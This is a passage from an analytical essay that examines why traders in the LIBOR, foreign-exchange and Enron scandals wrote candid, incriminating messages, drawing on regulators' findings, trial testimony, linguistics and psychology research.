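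He therefore prepared the story for angry hedge funds, not for the association. The CFTC calls the story false, and the chat supports this. The senior trader went on to write that the bank's three-month rate was near the top of the range and its six-month rate near the bottom, which he called "just the ideal level". If lenders had trusted the bank unusually well, both rates should have been low. He liked the gap between them for a reason he did not intend to disclose.

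This is the strongest evidence against the view that RBS's traders thought they were doing nothing improper. If the senior trader had believed that a bank could choose whichever figure within an honest range suited it, he could simply have said that the six-month figure was a reasonable estimate.

Still, the story shows only that he expected the bank's customers to object. They were on the other side of trades like his, and he might have wanted to keep them happy even if he thought they had no right to complain.

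### "Cartel" and "pure manipulation"

The CFTC also quotes RBS traders who called yen LIBOR a "cartel" and complained of "pure manipulation". It treats these remarks as evidence that the traders knew their own conduct was wrong, although both were about other banks.

On 20 August 2007, RBS's senior yen trader was in a chat with traders from two other banks when one of them asked about UBS's lending. The RBS trader, who was working in Tokyo, replied that yen LIBOR was "a cartel now" and that "they" were fixing it very high or very low in London. His remark about how much money LIBOR fixing could make comes from the same conversation, so he may have been marvelling at UBS's profits rather than his own.

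But he was involved. The same day, the backup submitter at RBS offered to lower the bank's yen rates by a basis point or more. The senior trader suggested waiting until after the next day's fixing, and the submitter agreed to leave the rates unchanged.

The yen manager's complaint of "pure manipulation" followed a similar pattern. Two days after requesting low rates himself, he complained about two rival banks that, according to a colleague, had gone high for "no reason". He could have thought that the rivals had gone outside the honest range while he had stayed within it, which on Hayes's view would be a real difference. But he had given no market reason for his own request either, writing only that "for choice we want lower libors".

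These messages make it hard to argue that the traders did not know LIBOR could be manipulated, or that they thought manipulation was harmless fun. The messages are weaker evidence that the traders saw themselves as manipulators. People often condemn a rival for conduct they excuse in themselves, and a trader who did so might keep writing candidly about his own requests.

### Lawful, accepted or harmless

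A trader who thought the practice was legitimate may have believed that it was lawful, that the market accepted it, or that it did no harm. He could have held any of these beliefs without the others, and the messages provide very different evidence about each.

The evidence gives the least support to the idea that the traders believed the practice was harmless. Any gain came at the expense of the bank's counterparties, and nobody at Hayes's trial disputed this. The RBS traders knew it from experience, since they worked out what a colleague's unwelcome submission would cost them. On the day of the "cartel" remark, the senior yen trader joked that if the rate fell, hedge funds would be kissing the submitter instead of phoning him, so he evidently knew that the rate mattered to them. At most, a trader might have thought that the sums were small and that his counterparties were professionals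 who could look after themselves.

It is much harder to tell whether they thought it was lawful, because the RBS traders hardly mention the law in the messages from before the investigations. English judges needed a decade to settle how the law applied, so a trader could have been sincerely mistaken about it, or never have considered it. The rules became clearer in June 2008, when the British Bankers' Association specified that submissions must reflect the views of the staff who managed a bank's cash, not those who ran its derivatives book. RBS took part in the review that led to this clarification, and its traders kept making requests afterwards. But the bank had no policy on LIBOR submissions until March 2011, and the traders may never have heard of the clarification.

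The messages are most useful as evidence of whether others accepted the practice. In February 2007 a UBS yen trader asked a friend at RBS to get the one-month rate set low for a few days, and promised to return the favour. The friend agreed and gave no sign of finding the request strange. Hundreds of other requests, within banks and between them, got the same response. The traders had good reason to think that the people who set LIBOR accepted the practice, though the explanation prepared for the hedge funds suggests that they did not expect the people who relied on LIBOR to accept it.

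The judge directed Hayes's jury that the standards of the market did not count, so this belief was no defence. It is still enough to explain a good deal of candour. A trader who was sure that the submitter would approve could type "low 6m please" without being sure that a court would.

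## The view that the talk was banter

A submitter who answered "np" to a request either agreed to it or wanted the trader to think so. People often tell colleagues what they want to hear, and they tease, boast and exaggerate. If much of the talk about moving rates was like this, the messages may sound candid but not accurately describe what anyone did. Juries acquitted six brokers in London who defended themselves largely on this basis in 2015, and three currency traders in New York who did so in part in 2018.

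### What banter is for

The linguist Geoffrey Leech treated banter as mock rudeness. Trudgill explains in *Where did banter come from* that people pretend to be rude to each other to emphasize that they belong to the same group. The listener has to work out that the speaker doesn't mean it, so the speaker's actual meaning is always in some doubt. *Banter as a discursive norm* (2023) argues that speakers exploit this doubt to get what they want, and that in some groups mock rudeness is the default way of talking.

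The FSA published a typical example when it fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012. In April 2006 a trader asked for low one-month and three-month dollar rates. He told the submitter to feel free to say no and said he would send coffees either way. The submitter replied, "Done…for you big boy". An outsider can tell that "big boy" is a joke between friends, but can't tell from the reply whether the submitter did what the trader asked.

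Traders also used chat to win status. When Citi made $99,000 at the European Central Bank fix, others in the chatroom wrote "impressive", "lovely" and "cnt teach that", according to IBTimes UK's *FX Fixing Transcripts*. After a profit of $513,000, a UBS trader described a man in his office who leaned back with his feet on the desk and announced that this was why he got the bonus pool. A trader who enjoys such praise has a reason to describe his manipulation openly, but he has equal reason to take credit for a lucky market move.

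Brokers had a more practical motive, because they depended on commission from the traders they talked to. City A.M.'s *Libor trial* reported that Darrell Read, one of the six brokers on trial, told the jury that banks held all the power and saw brokers as "barrow boys", or street traders, "paid to give prices and be entertaining". A broker who couldn't deliver the LIBOR rate a client wanted could still sound as though he was trying.

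*Trust, Discourse, and Corporate Corruption*, a 2026 linguistic study led by Matteo Fuoli, analysed transcripts of Enron traders' taped phone calls with people inside and outside the company. It sorted the ways speakers managed trust into five types. The most common was bonding, in which a trader presented himself as a friendly and supportive listener. Another was giving the listener reasons to trust him, which included boasting to seem competent. Enron's traders also confided privileged information significantly more often than the outsiders did, according to the University of Birmingham's *Forensic linguistics reveals the playbook of trust*. Friendliness and boasting were therefore part of how these traders got other people to cooperate, so a friendly tone doesn't show that a conversation was harmless.

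Some trading-floor talk is also action. In *Global Microstructures*, a 2002 study of currency traders at global investment banks, Knorr Cetina and Bruegger observed that traders carry out their transactions through conversations. A trader who accepts another's price in such a conversation has made a deal. But a broker who writes that he has spoken to a submitter is describing a separate event, which may not have happened.

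### The six brokers

The SFO charged six men with conspiring with Tom Hayes to influence yen LIBOR. Read, Colin Goodman and Danny Wilkinson had worked for the broker ICAP, Terry Farr and James Gilmour for RP Martin, and Noel Cryan for Tullett Prebon. Their trial opened at Southwark Crown Court in London on 6 October 2015, two months after a jury there had convicted Hayes. Business Recorder reported that prosecutors called them "willing and enthusiastic" participants.

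The case against the brokers looked very strong. *Libor trial*, by the journalist Liam Vaughan, describes reams of emails and instant messages in which they discussed the alleged rigging with Hayes, who had admitted conspiring with them. Regulators had already fined ICAP and RP Martin a total of $90 million for failing to curb the brokers' behaviour. The defendants told the court that they had received more than £450,000 from Hayes for promising to help.

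Most of them said that the promises were exaggerated or false. Read testified that he had lied to Hayes about his ability to influence LIBOR. When the published rate did not match what Hayes wanted, Read made up an excuse, such as his contact being in a meeting or off sick. Ridley (2015), in *Broker in Libor trial says would have gone from 'hero to zero'*, reports that Read was by then working for ICAP from New Zealand, where his pay had become "totally dependent" on Hayes. By 2010 his bonus exceeded £535,000. That gave him a strong reason to keep Hayes happy. But he said that actually favouring Hayes would have been "financially suicidal", because other banks would have complained and a broker needs customers on both sides of a trade. Pretending to favour Hayes would have kept him happy without provoking those complaints.

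Cryan had sent Hayes dozens of instant messages in 2009 promising to help manipulate the rate. He told the SFO that Hayes was too important a client to refuse and that he had feared being sacked, according to Connett (2015), in *Tom Hayes developed a 'God syndrome', court hears in Libor trial*. But he said he had never passed the requests on. In court he called this a ruse, which had earned his firm more than £200,000 in commission. When the prosecutor, Mukul Chawla, asked how he justified lying to one of his best customers, he replied, "It's called broking, Mr Chawla." Gilmour had similarly told investigators that he would "fob" Hayes off by agreeing to pass on a request and then doing nothing.

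Farr, by contrast, said he had tried to help Hayes by passing on his requests but had not known he was doing anything wrong, as Fortune's *Five Out of Six Brokers Cleared in UK's Second Libor Trial* (2016) reported. He had told the SFO that he did not know what the letters in LIBOR stood for or how a bank made its submissions. If that is true, his messages were honest accounts of what he was doing, and his defence is similar to that of the traders who thought the practice was legitimate.

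Brokers could have deceived Hayes in this way fairly easily. LIBOR moved for many reasons, and a trader in Tokyo could not hear what a broker said to a submitter in London. The broker could take credit when the rate went the way Hayes wanted and blame an absent colleague when it didn't. A broker lying to a demanding customer would also need details to be convincing, which weakens the argument a prosecutor might make that nobody would invent so much detail.

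The brokers had an obvious reason to say this once they were facing prison. The best check would have been a message or call in which the broker passed a request on to a submitter. Defence lawyers revealed that the SFO had no proof that Cryan had ever done so. This left the jury with little except his own messages, but it doesn't show that he was telling the truth, since he could have passed on a request without leaving a record.

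The SFO's attempt to tie the talk to particular dates also went badly. An investigator presented a calendar of days on which the defendants had allegedly manipulated LIBOR, and the prosecution had to admit that some of the dates were wrong. An earlier version had listed alleged manipulation by some defendants on days when they were on holiday. A defence barrister asked whether the prosecution was "making this up as they go along".

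Chawla had avoided much of this difficulty at Hayes's trial. According to *Hayes prosecution puts the focus on dishonesty*, he told the jury that the offence was the dishonest agreement, so it did not matter whether any request succeeded. The same argument did not work against a broker who said that he had only pretended to agree. To answer him, the prosecution needed evidence of what he did after sending the message.

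The jury retired on 26 January 2016, acquitted five of the men the next day, and cleared Read of his one remaining charge the day after that. In the Serious Fraud Office's *LIBOR defendants acquitted (update)* (2016), the office's director, David Green, said that the jurors "could not be sure" that the defendants had been party to a dishonest agreement. That is a fair reading of the verdict. The verdict does not establish that anybody's promises were false, and the jury also cleared Farr, who had said that his were real.

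The trial does show that a message can be incriminating and still be a false boast, which weakens some of the other evidence. More than 1,000 of the yen LIBOR requests that the FSA counted at UBS went to brokers. These requests are evidence of what the traders wanted, but not of how often the brokers acted on them. Similarly, when a broker told an RBS trader in a recorded call which banks he had already spoken to, the recording proves only that he said so.

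If Cryan and Read were telling the truth, their apparent candour was an act for Hayes, who was paying for help with LIBOR and had to believe he was getting it. But this explains only the brokers' side of the conversation. Nobody suggested that Hayes was joking when he asked for help, and if the brokers deceived him, it worked only because he was serious. Their account also makes them look more reckless in one respect, since they created saved evidence of a conspiracy they say they never joined.

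### The chatroom called "the cartel"

In October 2018 three British currency traders went on trial in New York, charged with conspiring to restrain trade. Richard Usher had worked for JPMorgan, Rohan Ramchandani for Citigroup and Chris Ashton for Barclays. Bloomberg's *British Cartel Traders Acquitted of Rigging Currency Market* reports that they allegedly coordinated their trades and manipulated the euro-dollar exchange rate from 2007 to 2013. They spent most of their working days in a private chatroom, where they shared market information, inside jokes and personal news. The defence described the chats as innocent banter between men trying to profit at one another's expense.

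The chatroom became known as "the cartel". Two of Usher's lawyers, Feldman and Gidley (2019), write in *What Headlines Missed About 'Cartel' Traders' Trial 1 Year Ago* that the name came from outsiders. But on 20 December 2011 traders at Citigroup, JPMorgan and UBS discussed whether a fourth trader would "add huge value to this cartell", as Swissinfo reported from documents published by the CFTC. The word alone proves little, because people can joke about being in a cartel whether or not they are in one.

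The rest of that conversation is more informative. *The Anatomy of Three Scandals* (Stenfors and Muchimba, 2022) reprints part of it. The traders asked whether they would still be comfortable sharing as much information and risk if the newcomer joined. They wondered whether he would tell the rest of his desk, and whether he would protect them as they protected each other against their own banks' branches. One worried that "he'll never tell us when at risk", meaning when he had a position of his own that could lose money. They called outsiders "numpty's", but otherwise this reads like a serious discussion of whether a new member would be reliable.

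The defence had evidence that what members told each other was not always reliable. The main prosecution witness, Matthew Gardiner, had traded for Barclays and UBS and helped organize the group. The government had promised not to prosecute him. Under cross-examination he agreed that traders typically shared some information about their orders and held a little back, a habit he had called "fix poker". A trader who said he had a large amount to buy might therefore have been telling his friends only part of the truth, or misleading them. Gardiner accepted that this habit was inconsistent with the open and honest communication he had thought was part of the agreement.

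Bloomberg reports that Gardiner also told the jury he had seen nothing illegal in the group's conduct before he began talking to prosecutors. According to Feldman and Gidley, he changed his mind only after more than a dozen meetings or discussions through lawyers, and an offer of immunity. They conclude that he "did not believe he was coordinating at the time". The testimony they quote does not support this. Gardiner agreed that he had thought the communication would help people coordinate their trading, and he told the jury that the group agreed on trading strategies. He later came to believe that this coordination was illegal, so he is a better example of someone who thought the practice was legitimate than of someone who was only bantering.

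The jury acquitted all three men after about five hours. None had testified. The foreman, Lucien Samaha, said that prosecutors had put a microscope on "something that probably was happening all the time" and that there was not enough evidence. The first part of his explanation sounds more like normalization than banter. The jurors also had to consider legal questions that had little to do with the chats' tone, including whether trading in London had substantially affected the American market and whether men who bought from and sold to one another were competitors.

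Regulators had meanwhile treated the chatrooms as serious misconduct by the banks. In November 2014 British, American and Swiss authorities imposed penalties totalling $4.3 billion on six banks. Barclays settled separately for $2.4 billion in 2015, and Quartz's *Traders are caught being horrible in online chat rooms yet again* reports that Barclays traders had also lied to customers about their orders. The Financial Conduct Authority (2015) found that some Barclays managers knew about the misconduct or took part in it. By the time of the New York verdict, more than a dozen institutions had paid about $11.8 billion worldwide, and JPMorgan, Citigroup, RBS and Barclays had pleaded guilty in the United States. British investigators, however, had dropped their criminal inquiry into individual traders for lack of evidence.

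We can't tell from the banks' settlements whether a trader was serious in a particular message. The competition lawyer Angus MacCulloch pointed out in Claims Journal's *Loose Lips and FX Tips* that a bank may settle because fighting would cost more, even if it doesn't think its conduct was especially bad.

The European Union's case challenges the banter defence more directly. In May 2019 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, fined several banks a total of about $1.2 billion over two groups of chatrooms, with names such as "Three Way Banana Split" and "Semi Grumpy Old Men". The traders had told each other about their clients' orders, their prices and their own open positions, and had sometimes agreed to hold off trading to help one another. Competitors can break EU law merely by discussing their prices or strategies, so the Commission could fine the banks without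 proving that the traders had tried to manipulate the 4 pm fix.

A trader who tells a competitor about a client's order has passed on the information, even if he jokes while doing it. The talk was itself the conduct, as it is when two traders agree a deal in a chat. Fix poker is a better defence than banter here, because a trader who lies about his orders gives his competitor less real information, but Gardiner spoke only of holding back "a little".

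### Checking the messages against the rates

For LIBOR, the talk and the submission were separate, so an investigator can compare each message with the rate the bank submitted afterwards. The investigator also needs some idea of what the bank would have submitted if nobody had asked. According to a Risk.net report, *Libor trial*, Chawla made a simple version of this comparison at Hayes's trial, using some of the messages and the rates that banks submitted the next day.

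The FSA did this more thoroughly for Barclays. It examined 111 requests about dollar LIBOR from January 2006 to August 2007 and 42 about Euribor from February 2006 to June 2008. For each request, it compared the bank's submission that day with its previous one. It also checked whether Barclays had moved up or down relative to the other banks on the panel, because a change in the market would tend to move them all together.

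| Benchmark | Requests checked | Submission matched the request | Unclear | Submission did not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar LIBOR | 111 | about 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Euribor | 42 | 86% | 2% | 12% |

Some of these matches must be coincidences, since a submission could easily move in the requested direction for other reasons. The percentages would be more useful next to a figure for days without requests. But coincidence is a poor explanation for some cases. On 19 February 2007 a trader asked for a low one-month Euribor rate, a high three-month rate and a low six-month rate. Barclays lowered its one-month and six-month figures by one basis point each and raised its three-month figure by two. On the previous working day, eleven banks had submitted a lower one-month figure than Barclays, and two had submitted a lower six-month figure. After the change, no bank was lower than Barclays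 on either. The number of banks with a higher three-month figure than Barclays fell from 26 to one.

In December 2006 another trader asked on a Thursday for a low three-month dollar rate the following Monday. Two seconds after confirming that a colleague would take notice of the request, the submitter set himself an electronic reminder for 11 am that Monday that read "USD 3mth LIBOR DOWN". He would not have needed the reminder if he had only been humouring the trader. Barclays lowered its figure by half a basis point for that one day.

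Occasionally a submitter wrote down what he would have submitted without the trader's request. In March 2006 one answered a request for a low three-month rate with "For you…anything". He said that he would submit a figure ending in 92.5, and that he would otherwise have gone for "93 at least". The opening words are banter, but the trader could see from the two figures how far the favour had moved the submitted rate.

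The submitters later gave the FSA different accounts. One said he had moved his figures by a basis point or two to satisfy the traders, though he thought Barclays could still have borrowed at those rates. Another thought he could justify his figures from market data even on days when he might have taken a request into account. A third denied taking the requests into account at all. The FSA nevertheless concluded that Barclays had taken requests into account many times, and its comparison of requests with submissions is good evidence for this.

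Investigators could check currency trades in a similar way because the trading platforms recorded orders. In the case of Citi's $99,000, those records confirm that Citi made most of the purchases on the platform around the time of the fix, so the congratulations referred to a real event. Feldman and Gidley object to using such market shares because traders could not see them at the time and even a $1 billion position was only 0.05 per cent of a $2 trillion trading day. They are right that a trader could not have known his exact share, but daily volume is a poor guide to how far someone could move a benchmark based on a minute or less of trading.

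The same checks also show that some of the talk had no effect on submissions. Barclays submitters received eleven requests about sterling LIBOR from a former colleague who had moved to another bank, and the FSA found that the submitters did not take them into account. About one in seven of the dollar submissions the FSA checked went against the trader's request. Some submitters may have refused openly, and others may have followed the market. A few could have promised to help and then carried on as usual, as Gilmour said he did with Hayes.

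## The view that they misjudged who would read the records

A Barclays submitter who granted a request and a broker who only pretended to grant one were both writing to a trader who wanted a favour. They may have been candid because they had that trader in mind, rather than the regulator or jury that read the message years later.

A trader might not have known that his employer kept copies of his messages. He might have known but not thought about it while typing, much as people forget the security cameras in a shop they visit every day. Or he might have thought about it and concluded that nobody would ever read the copies, which was usually correct until an investigation gave somebody a reason to look. Telling traders about the archive would therefore affect their candour differently in each case. It would inform the first trader, but it would help the second only briefly, and the third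 would carry on until the risk went up.

### What traders knew about recording

Ignorance that the records existed is the least likely of these explanations. Energy traders routinely taped their calls because a deal agreed by phone is otherwise hard to prove, according to the Associated Press' *How a Small Utility Exposed Enron Traders*. Currency traders could scroll up in a chat room and see old messages.

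In Britain, recording also became a legal duty. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) made the rules in 2008, and by March 2009 the law firm Akin Gump (2009) was telling clients that they must take reasonable steps to record relevant phone calls and keep relevant electronic messages for at least six months. The FSA had originally proposed three years, as the financial news service Mondo Visione reported. Akin Gump's note distinguished talk intended to lead to a deal from general conversation about market conditions, and a request for a low LIBOR could arguably have counted as either. The FSA later explained that it had exempted mobile phone calls mainly because it doubted that the technology for recording them was ready. That exemption lasted until 14 November 2011.

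For most of the period, then, a London trader who wanted to avoid being recorded could have used his mobile. Some traders may have done so without our knowing, because those calls left no record. But many others sent their requests through systems they had good reason to think were storing them.

When the Financial Services Authority proposed to end the exemption, firms objected that determined wrongdoers would find a way round any rule. In *Taping of mobile phones* (2010), the regulator accepted this but replied that even people who know about the recording "have been known to incriminate themselves". It was defending its own policy and gave no figures, but it had used such recordings in its investigations. Its experience suggests that people can know they are being recorded and still talk freely.

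There is less evidence about what individual traders were thinking. The UBS manager who warned a submitter about an open chat room in June 2009 clearly had readers in mind, but apparently only those who could read the messages that day.

A trader who knew about the six-month rule might also have assumed that older messages disappeared, but six months was only the minimum. RBS's chats from August 2007 were older than the rule, and the CFTC published them more than five years after the traders wrote them.

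### Writing with one person in mind

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) described five experiments suggesting that people overestimate how well they communicate by email. Participants had to decide whether a message was sarcastic or sincere. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, they were right about 75 per cent of the time when they heard the message and 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when they read it. The readers did not notice how often they were wrong.

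Another experiment helps to explain the overconfidence. Participants emailed a joke to someone and predicted how funny that person would find it. The British Psychological Society reports that those who had first watched a video of someone performing the joke were more likely to overestimate. They presumably still had the performance in mind, while the recipient had only the words. The researchers blamed egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view when guessing at someone else's.

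Friendship may make this worse. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) proposed in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness leads people to overestimate how well they communicate. Currency traders who had shared a chat room and its jokes for years could well have had this bias.

These findings help explain why a trader might write "big boy" or "cartel" without noticing how it would look to someone who didn't know his tone of voice. They are less helpful on the main question, because the participants knew who would receive the message and misjudged how that person would take it, whereas the traders' friends generally understood them very well. A person who struggles to take the recipient's point of view may find it even harder to imagine a stranger's, but that is an extrapolation.

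Psychologist John Suler's *The online disinhibition effect* (2004) discusses six reasons why people disclose more online than in person, including anonymity, invisibility, delays between messages and a weaker sense of authority. The article is theoretical and reports no measured effect that we could apply to traders. Anonymity doesn't fit, since the traders knew one another. *Haters, trolls and the online disinhibition effect* does quote a passage in which Suler says that being physically out of sight makes people less inhibited even when everyone's identity is known. But RBS traders also called out requests across the trading floor, and Enron's traders were extremely frank on the phone, so the screen can't have been the main reason for their openness.

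### Executives who hardly considered being caught

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School spent seven years corresponding with and interviewing nearly 50 convicted executives, some of them in prison, for his 2016 book *Why They Do It*. He had studied under the economist Gary Becker, who modelled crime as a decision that weighs expected benefits against expected costs. Soltes therefore expected that the executives had either valued the rewards very highly or underestimated the chance of being caught. In *The Psychology of White-Collar Criminals* (2018), he writes that the more he listened, the less their decisions looked like cost-benefit calculations.

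Soltes's best example is Sam Waksal, who ran the drug company ImClone and was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. After getting bad news about test results, Waksal phoned his daughter and told her to sell her shares, which were worth a couple of million dollars. Regulators routinely look for this sort of trade. Soltes told ProMarket that Waksal could not explain why he had done it.

Soltes thinks the executives lacked a gut feeling that they were harming anyone. He never feared that one of them would take $5 from his wallet, but some had in effect taken far more from his investments without feeling they had done much wrong. If he is right, nothing would have prompted them to wonder who else might read their messages.

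We should be careful with these accounts. The sample includes only people who were convicted, so it leaves out executives who weighed the risks well enough to escape. Someone who has been to prison may also prefer to say that he never thought about the risks than that he considered them and went ahead. Soltes emphasized "momentary lapses" of self-control in an interview with Fortune (2016). A lapse could explain Waksal's phone call, but not the more than 450 requests the UBS trader made in a year.

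Another of his observations fits the traders better. He believes that even during the most blatant frauds, the executives put their chance of facing criminal penalties at "nearly zero". A person can hold an estimate like that for years without working it out, even while knowing that the company is recording his calls.

### A memo for one client

Enron's lawyers did consider who would read what they wrote. In the autumn of 2000, California's utilities regulator subpoenaed the company, and its traders began explaining their strategies to lawyers at meetings in Portland, Oregon. Stephen Hall, an outside lawyer, testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2002 that Enron's counsel had asked him to write the strategies down for the first time (*Examining Enron*, 2004).

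Hall wrote bluntly in his memo of 6 December 2000 that the grid operator probably could not readily detect the "Death Star" scheme, because the operator saw only what happened inside its own area. He added that exporting power from California appeared to present no problem except a "public relations risk", which arose because the exports might have contributed to the emergency the state had declared the day before.

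The lawyers had reason to write this way, because the memo was for Richard Sanders, who oversaw Enron's litigation, and attorney-client privilege normally keeps such advice out of court. Hall testified that they also wanted the deceptive practices to stop. His supervising partner rewrote parts of the memo to stress the deception and delivered it with copies of California's laws on fraud and theft. Christian Yoder, an in-house lawyer, added his name so that managers would take the memo seriously. Sanders ordered a halt to certain strategies that month. But Michael Aguirre, a lawyer who was suing power companies, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Notes Spark a Renewed Call for Refunds* that the law firm's detailed bill showed its lawyers helping Enron to continue trading and avoid detection.

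Whichever account is right, the memo's authors correctly identified their reader in December 2000. But the privilege belonged to Enron, so Enron could give it up without asking the traders whose conduct the memo described. A year later the company was bankrupt, and in May 2002 its new managers handed the memo to the federal energy regulator, which put it online. An Enron lawyer said in CBS News' *Enron's 'Smoking Gun' Memos* that they could easily have kept it confidential. They decided that releasing it was the responsible thing to do.

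Other confidential advice also became public. In June 2001 Mintz, an Enron lawyer, sent the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, a list of steps to "minimize" what the company would have to disclose about its dealings with Fastow's partnerships. Mintz marked the document, *LJM Proxy Disclosures (2002)* (Mintz 2001), as a confidential attorney-client communication, but it is now a public trial exhibit.

Those documents are lawyers' descriptions of what other people were doing or planning. Timothy Belden, the head of the trading desk, was open about his own work with a reader he had chosen. In 1998 he told a supervisor in a performance review that his team kept saying it should do more "California gaming" but never did, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *New evidence*. He may have meant only clever use of the rules. Either way, he seems to have judged his reader correctly, since he presented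 the gaming as something his boss would want more of.

### The tapes that nobody played

Many of the Enron traders' recorded calls went untranscribed for years, even though the company had collapsed in scandal. The Snohomish County Public Utility District, a power supplier with 290,000 customers in Washington state, eventually did the work. In January 2001 it had signed a nine-year contract with Enron at more than four times the price it usually paid. It cancelled the contract that autumn, and Enron sued it for $122 million in lost profits.

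The Justice Department had seized recordings of the traders' calls. It had not reviewed them because, according to a federal prosecutor, that would cost too much. The energy regulator had not listened to them either, and it opposed Snohomish's request for copies, saying it wanted to protect criminal investigations.

Snohomish got 2,800 hours of recordings anyway. It spent about $30,000 converting them to a standard format and hired about a dozen temporary workers, who transcribed slightly more than a third of the recordings before the money ran out. The transcripts include traders joking about lying in negotiations and about stealing from "Grandma Millie" in California. The Associated Press puts the total cost at $100,000, or roughly $100 per hour transcribed. The total was less than a thousandth of what Enron was demanding from Snohomish, so the utility had a much better reason to pay than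 the agencies did.

A trader who assumed in 2000 that no official would ever play back his calls would have been nearly right. He could hardly have guessed that Snohomish, a small utility nearly 2,000 miles from Enron's headquarters, would play them instead. *Tapes Reveal Enron's Power Plant Rigging*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Snohomish later retrieved more emails and tapes from an Enron warehouse. Even then, an economist at the energy regulator thought the tapes might have "only scratched the surface" of potentially illegal activity, according to the Las Vegas Sun.

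### What the emails show about the top of the company

The emails became public faster. On 5 March 2003 the energy regulator announced that it would publish the evidence from its investigation and gave companies a week to comment. Enron did not respond, and it did not answer a later request to identify personal information that should stay private. The regulator released the material on 26 March, and two days later Enron filed the first of seven motions to remove parts of it. Employees phoned the regulator's hotline, worried that their personal details were on the internet.

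The regulator took the emails down on 7 April so that people could ask for some to be permanently removed. Its staff then reviewed 124,697 disputed documents, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004). Across three orders, the regulator cleared about 95,600 for release and withheld about 29,100, which contained material such as social security numbers, home phone numbers and personal photographs. Many of the cleared documents were trivial, including blank emails, news clippings and meeting notices.

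Researchers have used the collection ever since. Klimt and Yang, in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages belonging to 158 users, an average of nearly 4,000 each. The version described in the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* has about half a million messages and no attachments. Most of its roughly 150 users were senior managers.

But it did very little to help convict the two most senior executives, the chairman Kenneth Lay and the chief executive Jeffrey Skilling. John Hueston, who prosecuted both men, wrote that Lay did not use email and that Skilling used it only sparingly. Hueston (2007), in *Behind the scenes of the Enron trial*, agreed with the defence that no "smoking gun" document implicated either of them. The most incriminating document was a tally of secret side deals, but only Fastow and the chief accounting officer had initialled it. The prosecutors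 had to rely on witnesses, including Fastow, whose history of self-dealing made him easy to attack.

A jury convicted Lay and Skilling in May 2006, and a judge later vacated Lay's conviction because he died before he could appeal. Their case was mainly about Enron's finances, but what Skilling learned about California also came from conversation. Sanders testified that he told Skilling about the trading strategies and some of their nicknames on 20 June 2001, to prepare him for a public event in San Francisco. Sanders did not give Skilling the memo, and without his testimony there might be no evidence of that conversation.

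Lay and Skilling may have preferred to talk, or had assistants who wrote for them, so their lack of emails doesn't prove that they were protecting themselves or that they knew nothing. The collection is good evidence about people who wrote a lot, but it can make them look more to blame than bosses who mostly talked.

### When candour is a good bet

No one reviewed Enron's tapes or RBS's chats for years, so the traders' candour may have been a reasonable gamble that turned out badly. Simple arithmetic shows when the gamble would have been reasonable.

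Suppose that writing a request plainly, rather than hinting or making a detour to someone's desk, is worth $50 to a trader in saved time and avoided mistakes. Over 500 messages he gains $25,000. Suppose also that he will lose $1 million in pay, fines and legal costs if an investigator ever reads them. These numbers are invented, and they leave out prison, which is hard to price. If *p* is the chance that an investigator reads the messages, plain writing is worth it when:

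*p* × $1,000,000 < $25,000, or *p* < 2.5%

| Chance of being read | Expected loss | Gain from 500 plain messages | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $25,000 | $24,000 better off |
| 1% | $10,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 better off |
| 2.5% | $25,000 | $25,000 | Even |
| 10% | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 worse off |

The calculation assumes that the trader can suffer the loss only once, because an investigator who gets into the archive finds all 500 messages together. If the chance of being read is 1 per cent, sending a single incriminating message gains the trader $50 at an expected cost of $10,000. But once that message is in the archive, each further message gains another $50 and adds very little risk. After 200 messages, the gains have covered the expected loss. In practice, more messages do add some risk, because a long record makes a stronger case and rules out a careless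 remark as the explanation.

The chance of being read also grows with the time that the messages survive. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of an investigation that reaches this trader's messages. If his bank deletes them after six months, the chance that an investigator reads them is about 1 per cent, and plain writing pays. If the bank keeps them for six years, the chance is:

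1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4%

The expected loss is now about $114,000, more than four times the gain. A trader could have correctly judged that an investigation was unlikely in any given year and still made a bad bet, because he underestimated how long the bank would keep his messages.

An investigation makes every record in the archive more likely to be read. Before one starts, going through thousands of hours of calls or hundreds of thousands of emails seems unlikely to be worth the effort. A subpoena gives investigators the right to look, and the suspected conduct tells them which people and dates to look for. Companies also stop destroying records. Enron's lawyers testified that they had at one point removed every shredder from the trading operation. Investigators can then search years of email for a trader's name, or compare each of his requests with the rate his bank submitted that day. A trader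 may have sent one line at a time to dozens of people, none of whom saw the whole pattern, but an investigator can read all the messages in order in an afternoon.

Discretion would also have protected a trader only if his colleagues were discreet, so a trader with candid colleagues had less to gain from being careful. The archive held the submitter's answers as well as the trader's requests, and a broker might describe a private phone call in an email to someone else.

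The traders need not have made a calculation like this. Someone who sends candid messages for years and never hears about them again can easily come to feel that nobody reads them. But a trader who was weighing the risk should have become more careful as soon as it rose. The UBS manager recommended a newspaper article that questioned LIBOR, then asked for a higher rate about two hours later. That looks more like the behavior of someone who wasn't thinking about the archive than of someone who had calculated that it was safe.

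## The view that the writing did a job

A trader who wanted a lower LIBOR had to tell somebody, often in another building or time zone. On this view, much of the manipulation could not have happened without the messages. Traders used them to make requests, keep track of favours and take credit when a favour worked, and some bank staff used them to protect themselves in case the conduct came out. If this view is right, people won't bother to write when a message would be of no use to them.

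### Before and after the desks moved

The best test comes from RBS, where the people and their jobs stayed much the same while the distance between them changed. In October 2006, senior managers put derivatives traders and submitters on the same desks so that they would talk about market conditions. By December the main Swiss franc derivatives trader was sitting next to the submitter. According to the CFTC, he then made most of his requests in person and wrote mainly when the submitter was away. In 2009 he used Bloomberg chats more often, particularly after the bank separated the desks that spring.

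The yen traders also wrote to people who were far away but often talked to those nearby, sometimes within a single request. In May 2007 the senior yen trader, who was in Tokyo, asked a colleague to "drop a note" to the submitter in London requesting low one-month and three-month rates. The colleague replied that he "just gave him a shout" instead, and that the submitter was already on it. In September 2009, after the desks had moved, another trader answered a similar request by saying he was going over to the submitter's desk.

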